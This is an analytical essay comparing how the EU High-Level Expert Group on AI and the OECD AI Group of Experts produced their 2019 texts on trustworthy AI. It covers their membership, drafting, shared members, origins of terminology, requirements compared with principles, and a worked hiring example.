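# The OECD AI Group of Experts and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI: a comparison

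## The two expert groups and how each wrote its text

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and the AI Group of Experts at the OECD (AIGO) were two advisory groups that worked at the same time, between mid-2018 and the spring of 2019, on principles for the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI HLEG, 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed, wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) and released them on 8 April 2019. AIGO, a group of over 50 people, prepared material for the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), which the Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019 and which contains the OECD AI Principles. (The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, which dates from 2022, has the same abbreviation and is a different body.)

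Both texts aim to promote trustworthy AI, neither is legally binding, and some people sat in both expert groups. The EU experts wrote and signed the published text themselves, while the OECD experts submitted a proposal and governments wrote the final text.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and takes advice from about 700 outside expert groups, according to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the AI HLEG from inside the Commission, so her account of its work is well informed but also sympathetic. In April 2018 the Commission presented an AI strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for economic and social change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. By the end of that year, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the UK had their own ethics exercises under way, and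 a company selling across the single market risked meeting different ethical advice in each country. The Commission wanted one European framework, concrete enough for the people who build and run AI systems to use.

The OECD is a forum in which governments compare policies and agree on common standards. It had 36 member countries in 2019, and the EU takes part in its work. The OECD wanted policy that would be stable across borders. In *Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2019), its Secretary-General described the goal as guidelines to help policymakers create "a predictable yet stable policy environment" for innovation in trustworthy AI.

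### The Commission's group

The Commission opened a public call for members on 9 March 2018 and closed it a month later. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members of three kinds: individuals acting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations such as companies, universities and trade unions, which would send a representative. Members of the European, national and regional parliaments could not apply. The work was unpaid. The Commission received nearly 500 applications, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), and on 14 June it announced 52 appointments, more than the 30 it had advertised. Smuha reports that the members came from 28 countries and that 44 per cent were women. They included philosophers, lawyers, computer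 scientists, consumer advocates, trade unionists and people from industry.

The EU group decided independently what to write, but DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, picked its members, appointed its chair, supplied its secretariat and had to agree to its rules of procedure. DG Connect also stated in the call that nothing the group delivered would bind the Commission to any particular follow-up.

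Forty-four of the 52 members attended the first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). Officials split the members into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for a second report with recommendations on policy and investment. They also announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, one of the members, would be the chair. The experts then broke into four small groups to rank themes and principles for the guidelines. They wanted to avoid restating rights that data protection law and other EU rules already cover, and to create a framework that people could put into practice and test on use cases. The second aim later led to the assessment list, a set of questions for practitioners that forms the last chapter of the Guidelines.

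At a workshop on 20 September, the two vice-chairs, Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan, presented a draft structure based on "Trusted AI", which meant having the right ethical intent and implementing it properly in the technology. The title of the group's guidelines instead uses "trustworthy", which some experts at the workshop preferred because, according to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), it was up to people to earn trust by showing good outcomes from AI.

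The EU group drafted in rounds, with deadlines on 21 October, 16 November and 3 December. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for the meeting of 8 November, lists twelve subgroups. Judging by their names, four worked on the Guidelines (core values and principles, red lines, implementation of trusted AI, and a checklist based on use cases) and eight on the policy recommendations, with subjects such as skills, data and funding. Every member had to join the core writing team of two subgroups. A closing slide includes the line "need more written contributions", so some members probably wrote more than others.

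The timetable in the call set the draft for summer 2018, which was unrealistic for a group that first met at the end of June. The draft came out on 18 December instead. Anyone could comment on it for six weeks through an online form, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports more than 500 comments. On 22 January 2019 the group also met senior officials from the member states, who gave feedback on the draft but did not negotiate it.

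Commenters disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative and others too optimistic, and about speculative future systems, which had also divided the experts. Where the comments agreed, the group changed the text. It linked the chapters more closely and added a section on what to do when principles conflict. It also dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because commenters thought the framework should apply to all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made.

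The consultation's most consequential effect was to make lawfulness a separate component of trustworthy AI, the text's central definition. Many commenters thought the draft blurred ethics and law, and some saw a risk of "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to stave off binding rules. Someone had already asked at the first meeting for a legal framework to go alongside the ethical one. A small legal task force reviewed the document. The draft had given trustworthy AI two components, (1) respect for fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles and (2) technical robustness. The final version has three, requiring trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Alongside the final version, the Commission's online platform carried a summary of the comments and of how the group had dealt with them.

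Under the call, the group had to adopt its texts by consensus. If consensus failed, a simple majority would decide, and members who voted against or abstained could have their reasons annexed. Smuha explains that any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but every member signed, after nine meetings, the last on 18 and 19 March 2019. Smuha argues that consensus prevented any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. That seems partly fair, but because the group could fall back on a majority vote, a small minority had less power than a veto would have given it. Although every member signed, the group stated on the first page that not every member necessarily agreed with every statement in the document.

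The assessment list was unfinished when the Guidelines appeared. The group had planned to try it out on a few use cases first, but ran out of time. It had nine months to write its first report, with a second due soon after, and its size made it unwieldy. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group, on digital change in labour markets, which also had nine months but only nine members. The experts therefore proposed piloting the list after publication, and the Commission agreed. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations that tried the list could answer an open survey or upload feedback to the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum on AI, and the organisers interviewed some of them in depth. The group presented the revised list in July 2020.

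### The OECD's group

The OECD had started earlier, with a foresight forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where government delegates work on digital policy, agreed to form an expert group. The committee wanted a draft Recommendation to follow during 2019. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the experts' task was to "scope principles" that would encourage people to trust and adopt AI. Governments thus asked the experts to outline the instrument and kept the drafting for themselves.

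There was no open call. Government delegations nominated members, and so did four standing committees through which outside interests advise the OECD: one for business (BIAC), one for trade unions (TUAC), one for civil society (CSISAC) and one for the internet's technical community (ITAC). The OECD secretariat invited the rest. The OECD's list of participants has 55 members, who break down as follows:

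| Who put them forward | Members |
|---|---|
| Government delegations (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business committee | 4 |
| Trade union committee | 2 |
| Civil society committee | 2 |
| Technical committee | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

Three of the 23 countries (Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were not OECD members. Some government nominees were not officials; both of Japan's, for example, were university professors. The invited experts included people from MIT, Harvard, OpenAI, DeepMind and UNESCO. Even so, governments and the Commission had chosen 33 of the 55 members before the first meeting. An academic without connections could get into the Brussels group by sending in a CV, but could join AIGO only through a delegation, a committee or an invitation.

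AIGO met four times. It first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a note by the trade union committee TUAC, which had two people at the meeting. It met again in Paris in November and at MIT in January 2019. The last meeting was in Dubai on 8 and 9 February, according to *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica* (Juárez Mojica, 2019), a report to Mexico's telecommunications regulator.

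Two subgroups did the technical groundwork. Javier Juárez Mojica and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, moderated "What is AI". Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA moderated "AI system lifecycle", which covered the stages of an AI system from design to operation. Boujemaa was also vice-chair of the AI HLEG.

The proposal was first planned in three tiers but adopted in two parts. A fortnight after the experts' first meeting, *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a slide presentation by two OECD officials, set out a plan for general principles such as well-being and accountability, operational principles for the design, development and operation of AI, and principles for policy frameworks. The adopted Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations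 to governments. It has no separate operational tier, though some of that material remains in the principles, for instance in a clause on managing risk at each phase of the lifecycle. The experts may well have removed the tier themselves. On 25 February 2019, while the draft was still with governments, Gurría said in a speech that the group had agreed in Dubai on "a set of proposed values and policies", which already sounds like two parts. He was summarising, though, so the phrase is weak evidence.

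AIGO's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, came out in November 2019, six months after ministers adopted the Recommendation. In the abstract, the OECD highlights two contributions, a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. AIGO's two subgroups covered these same subjects, and "AI system" and "AI system lifecycle" are the first two terms governments defined in the Recommendation, so it is easy to trace the definitions back to the experts.

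The record is less clear for the principles. According to the OECD's abstract, the experts' work informed the draft, and according to the background note to the Recommendation, the drafters drew on AIGO's final document. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where two AIGO members worked, says the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the Principles. These descriptions all allow for considerable rewriting, but none identifies a change that governments made.

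However much the draft was rewritten, the CDEP approved a final version only five weeks after Dubai, at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, having consulted other OECD bodies. It probably helped that Wonki Min, a vice-minister in Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both AIGO and the CDEP. Outside experts were still involved at this stage, but the negotiation was between governments. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, reports that her organisation, the World Privacy Forum, had a delegate's place at the CDEP meetings after she had served in AIGO. She says the committee made its decision at about 4 p.m. on 15 March. The OECD's account of the process mentions no public consultation on the draft.

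Ministers adopted the text on 22 May. The OECD (2019) announced that its 36 members had signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

The Guidelines appeared six weeks before the Recommendation, but the CDEP had finished its draft of the Recommendation on 15 March, three days before the AI HLEG's last meeting. Government negotiators in Paris could therefore have read the December draft of the Guidelines but could not have worked from the final version.

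### Authorship, commitment and legal force

The EU experts wrote the Guidelines themselves, so they could go into detail. The Guidelines start with ethical principles, move to requirements, and then to questions that a developer can answer. Smuha calls them more elaborate and more concrete than the OECD principles, which she finds relatively abstract. She had a stake in the comparison, but the difference is easy to see, since the five OECD principles take up barely two pages. Outsiders could also follow the drafting through a public draft, published comments, a response to those comments and the final text. But nobody outside the group had agreed to the Guidelines, and they committed no company or government because the 52 members signed as experts.

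At the OECD, governments went through the wording before endorsing it, a process that favours phrases everyone can accept. The Recommendation repeatedly qualifies duties with the phrase "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", which is easy to agree to, whether experts or diplomats added it. The method also makes it hard to know whom to credit or blame for a given line, and the experts were not signatories, so they could not withhold their signatures if they disliked the result. In return, they got an instrument backed by 42 governments, several of them from outside the OECD's membership.

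Neither group had formal power. The Commission's register of expert groups lists the AI HLEG as "Informal, Temporary" (copy in EU Monitor, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The OECD's terms of reference (2024) also describe its 2018 group as informal, and state that the group's successors take no official decisions and issue no official guidance on the OECD's behalf.

Both texts are described as non-binding, but their legal status differs. Following the Guidelines is voluntary. The Commission welcomed them in a Communication in April 2019, but they remained the work of an independent group. The Guidelines state that they do not replace present or future regulation. Many of their principles correspond to duties under existing EU law, which bind companies whether or not they follow the Guidelines.

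The Recommendation is an official OECD legal instrument that ranks below a Decision, which binds all members except those that abstain. A Recommendation creates no legal obligation, but the OECD ascribes "great moral force" to it and expects adherents, the governments that have formally committed to it, to do their utmost to implement it. Members that do not intend to comply usually abstain when it is adopted. Its worth therefore depends on whether anyone checks implementation, and governments instructed the CDEP to monitor this and report to the Council within five years. The nearest equivalent on the EU side was the piloting phase, in which organisations gave their views on the assessment list but did not have to show that their AI systems met the requirements.

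## Shared members, observers and the European Commission's part in both groups

Two people belonged to both expert groups, Nozha Boujemaa and Robert Kroplewski. Smuha describes the overlap only as "a number of experts". The European Commission's minutes of the AI HLEG's June 2018 meeting list 52 members, present or excused. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2018) lists 51, because three of the original members had left by December and two new ones had joined. None of those five was in AIGO. Below its list of 55 AIGO members, the OECD thanks 17 other people for helping the group or its subgroups, and none of them was in the AI HLEG.

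Boujemaa was the better placed of the two to carry ideas between the groups. As a vice-chair of the EU group, she had helped present the "Trusted AI" structure four days before AIGO first met. The OECD secretariat had invited her to AIGO as an expert. She co-moderated its lifecycle subgroup, which dealt with the stages of an AI system rather than ethical principles, but she was also a full member of AIGO, which discussed both.

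The AI HLEG's list describes Kroplewski as a solicitor who advised the Polish government. In AIGO, he was Poland's nominee and represented its minister for digital affairs, so he took part on behalf of a government that would later negotiate the text.

Four organisations had different people in each group:

| Organisation | AI HLEG | AIGO |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Francesca Rossi | Barry O'Brien |
| Element AI, a Canadian company | Jean-François Gagné | Jason Stanley |
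| Google and DeepMind | Jakob Uszkoreit (Google) | Verity Harding (DeepMind) |
| IEEE, the engineers' association | Raja Chatila | Konstantinos Karachalios |

These links are weaker evidence of contact than a shared member. Rossi is an AI researcher, whereas O'Brien worked in government affairs at IBM in Ireland and came to AIGO through the OECD's business committee. Uszkoreit belonged to the Google Brain research team, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, while Harding co-led DeepMind's ethics unit. Colleagues may have exchanged information, but large companies often send people to two consultations with little coordination.

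### Officials in both rooms

The European Commission ran the AI HLEG and also had two officials in AIGO, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, whom the OECD listed as a separate delegation. Orssich and her DG Connect colleague Cécile Huet had attended the AI HLEG's first meeting in June. Orssich probably helped at the September workshop too, since the slides for it, *First Workshop* (European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018), assign "Cécile & Irina" to a room where one of four groups discussed "Trusted AI".

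The OECD was also represented at the AI HLEG's first meeting, where Karine Perset, one of the two officials who presented the plans for AIGO that October, was among 11 observers. The minutes do not name the speakers in the discussions, so they do not show whether she spoke. She heard an official from the digital commissioner's private office stress that Europe had to engage globally. The OECD secretariat therefore knew about the Brussels project first-hand three months before its own experts met. The World Bank and Japan's mission to the EU also sent observers. UNESCO sent apologies, and one of its senior officials later joined AIGO.

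The EU is not a member of the OECD, but the Commission takes part in the organisation's work under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention of 1960. In practice, Commission officials sit alongside the members' delegates, join in the discussion and can propose wording. They have no vote and do not formally take part when the OECD Council adopts a legal instrument.

The Commission's lack of a vote hardly mattered in AIGO, because the group only gave advice. The Commission had two seats there, as many as France or Japan and one fewer than Korea or the United States. In the CDEP, its officials could comment on the draft Recommendation as government delegates did. This kept the Commission involved after AIGO's work ended in February 2019, whereas only a few of the group's outside experts, such as Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, are known to have followed the text into the committee.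 At the Council, the member countries made the decision. The EU was not one of the 42 adherents in May 2019 and adhered only in 2024.

EU governments did have votes, and they made up 23 of the OECD's 36 members in 2019. They had also nominated 12 of the 31 government experts in AIGO. The senior officials who commented on the draft Guidelines in January 2019 included officials from Norway and Switzerland as well as the EU member states. According to Smuha, they had already met the AI HLEG in Helsinki in October 2018. Many of the governments at the CDEP's March meeting had therefore already considered the AI HLEG's draft, though not necessarily through the same ministry.

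### Where the OECD got "trustworthy AI"

Smuha wrote in the summer of 2019 that the OECD "decided to use the same concept" of trustworthy AI that the AI HLEG had put forward. She lists this decision, the shared experts and the Commission's seat in AIGO as reasons why the two texts resemble each other, but she cites no document for the decision.

The EU group's wording can be dated fairly well. At the first meeting, in June 2018, members wanted assurance that people could develop and use AI systems "in a trustworthy manner", which described conduct rather than a kind of AI. In September the working title was "Draft AI Ethics Guidelines for Trusted AI", with "trusted" defined in the workshop slides as "responsible and robust". At the 8 November meeting, one drafting subgroup still had "trusted AI" in its name. By 18 December the group had changed the title to "Trustworthy AI", defined the term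 and called it its "north star".

On the OECD side, the slides Perset and Nishigata presented on 10 October 2018 describe AIGO as scoping principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI". They group issues such as transparency, privacy, safety and liability under the heading "trust", but do not use the phrase "trustworthy AI". The earliest dated OECD use found so far is in Gurría's speech of 25 February 2019, about "innovation for trustworthy AI". In that speech he still described AIGO's task as fostering trust in AI.

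The OECD therefore seems to have taken up the phrase between October and February, and the AI HLEG published its draft in the middle of that period. AIGO had two meetings left after the draft came out, so its members had time to read it. At least one government was following both groups. An early 2019 briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office describes AIGO's results on one page and the AI HLEG's draft on the next.

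The CDEP finished its draft before the AI HLEG's last meeting, so the AI HLEG could have influenced the OECD text only through the December draft of its Guidelines, earlier working papers or people who knew those documents.

The dates fit Smuha's account, but the concern with trust is older than the AI HLEG. The OECD dates AIGO's task of fostering "trust in and adoption of AI" to May 2018, a month before the Commission appointed its experts. That wording closely resembles an earlier G7 aim. According to a 2018 summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7's innovation ministers set the aim of increasing trust in AI and acceptance of it in March 2018, and planned a dialogue among governments, companies and others with the OECD's support.

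The G7 ministers also wanted a shared vision of "human-centric" AI. The term appears in both the AI HLEG's December draft and the preamble to the Recommendation, so a reader of only those two texts could easily assume that the OECD took it from Europe.

OECD accounts credit Japan with starting the discussion. Gurría said that Japan's 2016 G7 presidency had "ignited a debate" about the wider effects of technologies such as AI, and that the OECD had been working in that direction since. At a G7 meeting in April 2016, the Japanese minister presented principles for AI developers, intended to help people use AI safely and with confidence, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *国際的な議論等諸外国の動向* (2018), a briefing on AI policy abroad. Japan also had two nominees in AIGO. One of them, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, chaired the Japanese government's council on principles for a human-centric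 AI society. He spoke about the council's work at an MIT conference on 15 January 2019, held back to back with AIGO's third meeting.

Some of the OECD's language also came from AIGO. According to the Cabinet Office's 2019 briefing, the experts' results covered principles for "responsible stewardship" of AI and matters for national policy and international co-operation, and the OECD secretariat would then draft a Recommendation from them. The first part of the adopted text is headed "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The briefing is also stronger evidence than Gurría's speech that the experts themselves dropped the three-tier plan.

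If the OECD borrowed "trustworthy AI" from Brussels, it borrowed the term more than the concept. The AI HLEG's December draft gave trustworthy AI a two-part definition, while the Recommendation opens by defining five terms but does not define this one. The two texts are closer on competitiveness. The OECD's preamble refers to making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", and the draft had argued that trustworthy AI would enable "responsible competitiveness". The Commission would certainly have welcomed this argument, but so would most economics ministries.

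The OECD probably took the phrase from the AI HLEG. It had just appeared in the title of a well-publicised EU document, and at least four members of AIGO knew the document's history or its sponsor. The main reason for doubt is that "trustworthy" is an obvious adjective for a group whose task is to foster trust, and participants in the AI HLEG's own workshop had moved from "trusted" to "trustworthy" within a day.

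Knowing when someone in AIGO first used the phrase would help most in identifying its source. If it was at the Paris meeting in November 2018, the published draft cannot have been the source, which would leave personal contact or coincidence. If it was in January or February, the draft becomes the most likely explanation. The public record does not show when the phrase was first used in AIGO, or what the Commission's delegates proposed there or in the CDEP. The background note to the Recommendation does not credit the AI HLEG and mentions the EU only as one of several bodies whose work the CDEP should take into account in future. This is weak evidence either way, because such texts rarely explain where their wording came from.

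The OECD group could also have influenced the EU group. AIGO finished its work in Dubai on 9 February 2019, and the AI HLEG met on 14 and 28 February and in March before it adopted the Guidelines. Boujemaa, Kroplewski and the Commission's officials could all have told the AI HLEG what the OECD experts had agreed.

The final EU text has a requirement on "societal and environmental wellbeing", while none of the ten requirements in the December draft was about society at large or the environment. The experts may just have moved the idea from one chapter to another. The draft had included an ethical principle of beneficence, or doing good, which Smuha names as one of the most controversial points in the AI HLEG and which is absent from the final four principles. The new requirement could also reflect the OECD's list of possible principles, which inclusive growth and well-being had headed since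 October, but a move within the EU text is the simpler explanation.

### The Commission's aim of spreading its approach

On 8 April 2019, the day the Guidelines came out, the Commission adopted a Communication (a formal statement of policy) titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric AI* (COM(2019) 168). It supported the Guidelines' seven requirements and encouraged everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI to apply them. Smuha points out that expert reports rarely become the subject of a Communication, which needs the agreement of all the commissioners' offices and departments. They agreed to this one within a few weeks.

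The Commission also said in the Communication that it would continue to "bring the Union's approach to the global stage", and that the EU could lead the development of international guidelines and, if possible, of a way to assess compliance with them. The CDEP had approved the OECD text more than three weeks earlier, so the Communication could not have shaped the draft. It is still good evidence of what the Commission wanted, and it suggests what the Commission's delegates may have been trying to achieve in Paris. It also gave the Commission, and those who had worked for it, an interest in presenting the OECD principles as a European success.

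The OECD's announcement of 22 May says that the principles "have the backing of the European Commission" and mentions the AI HLEG's Guidelines in the same sentence. It does not suggest that one text derived from the other. The Commission's backing was a political endorsement and did not make the EU an adherent.

A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. Smuha treats this as a further spread of the AI HLEG's ideas and says that China and Russia had taken no part in the OECD exercise. She is right about China, but Russia had nominated two members of AIGO. And because the principles came from the OECD text, China and Russia welcomed the OECD's version of trustworthy AI, without the AI HLEG's seven requirements or its assessment list.

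## What the two 2019 texts ask for, and of whom

The AI HLEG defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with all applicable laws and regulations. It also has to be ethical, because laws can lag behind technology or fall short of ethical norms. The group included robustness, both technical and social, because a system can do harm even when the people behind it mean well. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Smuha quotes a passage saying that if the conditions conflict, "society should endeavour to align them", which gives little guidance to a company with a product to release.

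The definition covers people and organisations as well as software. Some commenters on the December draft had objected that trust exists only between people, so a machine cannot be trustworthy. The group added a paragraph explaining that the definition applies to the whole setting in which a system operates, including everyone who develops, deploys or uses it. By this definition, an employer can make a well-built system untrustworthy by using it badly.

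The experts based the text on fundamental rights: those in the EU Treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. Smuha says this helped a very mixed group find common ground and made the framework easier to accept outside Europe. This choice also ties a voluntary text to rights that courts already enforce.

Readers of the Recommendation have to infer what trustworthy AI is from its five principles. The preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the second principle calls for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, so the two texts share much of their legal background. But the Recommendation does not make lawfulness a separate condition, and its five principles do not mention ethics. The word "ethical" appears only in the advice to governments on research and data sharing.

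In the preamble, the OECD calls trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI", as well as a way to compete. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had similar motives. In the December draft, it warned that people might be slow to take up AI that was not demonstrably worthy of trust, and that Europe would then lose much of the economic benefit. The group was clearer than the OECD about what makes a system deserve trust, which matters because people can trust and adopt a system that does not deserve it.

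### From principles to questions

The Guidelines begin with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. The experts derived seven requirements from these principles and based the questions in the assessment list on those requirements.

The five OECD principles are roughly as general as the seven requirements. The table lists each requirement, as Smuha and the European Commission summarise it, beside the nearest OECD principle.

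| EU requirement | What it includes | Where the OECD text covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed decisions, human oversight | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability | Robustness, security and safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data | Human-centred values and fairness; privacy risks come under robustness, security and safety |
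| Transparency | Traceability, explanations, telling people they are dealing with AI | Transparency and explainability; traceability comes under robustness, security and safety |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving those affected | Human-centred values and fairness; risks of bias come under robustness, security and safety |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; democratic values come under human-centred values and fairness |
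| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Accountability; challenging an outcome comes under transparency and explainability |

One OECD principle, human-centred values and fairness, covers most of three EU requirements. It lists values, from dignity and privacy to social justice and labour rights, and includes a sentence on safeguards. The Guidelines give privacy its own requirement, which also covers data quality and who may access the data.

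Traceability means keeping records from which someone can later reconstruct how a system reached a result. The EU experts put it under transparency, while the OECD text puts it under robustness, so that people can analyse a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries. The duty is much the same in both texts, so comparing only the headings would exaggerate the difference.

Both texts have a heading for accountability, but they ask for different things under it. The OECD principle is a single sentence that makes organisations answerable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. The EU requirement also covers audits, the reporting of negative effects, and redress for people harmed by a system. Smuha gives auditability as her example of how the Guidelines go further, and she is right that the OECD principles do not mention audits.

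In some places the Recommendation is broader. Its first principle asks everyone to actively pursue beneficial outcomes, such as reducing inequality or enhancing creativity. This is close to the principle of beneficence, which the AI HLEG had argued over and dropped. The OECD principles also name internationally recognised labour rights.

The assessment list has no equivalent in the Recommendation, although governments instructed the CDEP to develop practical guidance afterwards. The EU experts wrote the list mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They expected each organisation to adapt it to its own use of AI and to involve managers as well as technical staff. They also warned that compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance",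 as quoted in the online guide *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*.

### Advice to governments

The second half of the Recommendation consists of five recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research and development, and in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy;
- foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including infrastructure and safe ways to share data;
- shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, for example through controlled tests;
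- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers who lose their jobs;
- co-operate internationally.

The Guidelines have no part advising governments, because the AI HLEG gave that advice in a separate report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of 26 June 2019. The group addressed this report to the EU institutions and the member states. Like the OECD's advice, it covers investment and competitiveness, and it proposes a single European market for trustworthy AI. Comparing only the Guidelines with the Recommendation can therefore give the false impression that the EU experts had nothing to say about economic policy.

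The two sets of advice differ most on regulation. The OECD text advises governments to review and adapt their rules, "as appropriate", to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. According to Smuha, the AI HLEG asked the EU to consider requiring traceability, auditability and oversight before release for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. It also proposed possible regulation on surveillance, the scoring of citizens and whether AI systems should have to identify themselves as AI. These were suggestions to consider, but they pointed towards binding duties for companies.

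### Addressees, reach and qualifiers

The Guidelines are for "AI practitioners", which covers every person or organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI, except end users and consumers. The Recommendation addresses its principles to two audiences. It recommends that adherents promote and implement them, and separately calls on all "AI actors", those with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, to do the same. Both texts therefore address companies. The OECD's wider term "stakeholders" also includes people who are only affected by a system.

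The AI HLEG meant its framework for all AI used in Europe, while the OECD's call to AI actors has no territorial limit. Both texts would be relevant to an American company selling a diagnostic tool to a French hospital, but only the OECD Recommendation would apply if the company sold the tool in Ohio.

Four of the five OECD principles contain a qualifier about context and the state of the art. The exception is the first, which is very general. The qualifiers weaken some duties more than others. The duty to respect human rights, for example, has no qualifier, but the duty to adopt safeguards for those rights does. Some flexibility is sensible, since a spam filter needs fewer safeguards than a system that allocates welfare benefits. But the text does not say who judges what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides first.

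The EU experts also allowed for context. They noted in the draft that recommending songs is less sensitive than recommending medical treatment, and in the final text the need for audits depends on the level of risk. Unlike the OECD text, the Guidelines contain a rule for when principles conflict. Practitioners should weigh the options and document the trade-off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". The OECD's definition of the lifecycle mentions that an operator may retire a system at any point, but the text doesn't specify when the operator should do so.

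### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose that a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview.

Under the Guidelines, both companies should first comply with the law, which here includes the EU's rules on data protection and equal treatment at work. Before building the tool, the developer should assess how it could affect fundamental rights. In the draft, the experts asked for special attention to unequal relationships, such as those between employers and employees. The developer should examine the training data, because a tool that learns from past hiring decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. It should also test the tool's accuracy, make it accessible to applicants with disabilities, and keep records of the data and the development process.

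The employer has to arrange human oversight. The Guidelines describe three forms: a person can intervene in each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), or keep overall control of whether and how to use it ("human-in-command"). Intervening in each decision seems the natural choice for rejections, but an employer with thousands of applicants may well prefer to monitor the system instead.

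The assessment list turns these duties into questions. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020) quotes several from the revised version of July 2020, including whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether an organisation has set up ways to obtain redress. An employer that had bought the tool would need the developer's help to answer the question about audits, so the list could be useful when the two negotiate a contract.

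Some answers will conflict. For example, checking whether the tool puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which many applicants would rather keep private. In the draft, the experts mention this tension between correcting bias and protecting privacy but do not resolve it. They expect companies to record how they dealt with it.

Under the Recommendation, the developer and the employer are both AI actors. They should respect non-discrimination, privacy and labour rights, and provide safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", which here would mean letting a recruiter overrule the score. They should keep the tool traceable and manage its risks, including bias, at each phase of its lifecycle. How much each company should do depends on its role, the context and, for some duties, its ability to act. The principles do not divide the work any further,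 so each company could try to leave bias testing to the other.

Under the OECD text, a rejected job applicant should know that the employer used AI, be able to understand the outcome, and be able to challenge it using "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the factors and logic behind it. The EU Guidelines call for an explanation suited to the person receiving it and for accessible redress. Redress goes further than the OECD text, since a successful challenge should lead to some remedy. However, the EU experts may have promised more than developers could deliver. Klöver and Fanta point out in *No red lines*, an article on the drafting, that researchers were still looking for an acceptable way to explain the decisions of complex algorithms.

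Neither text gives the applicant a claim she can take to court. If the employer ignores her, she has to rely on whatever discrimination and data protection law applies where she lives.

### What the EU experts left out or softened

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the AI HLEG, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. The final Guidelines do not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They cover most of the same subjects, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, but as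 "critical concerns" that need careful thought rather than as prohibitions.

Metzinger blamed the industry representatives. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 experts came from companies or their associations and only four were specialists in ethics. The two members' accounts agree, and industry had an obvious interest in the outcome, but this does not prove who did what. The public consultation probably did not cause the change, because the December draft already referred to "areas of critical concern".

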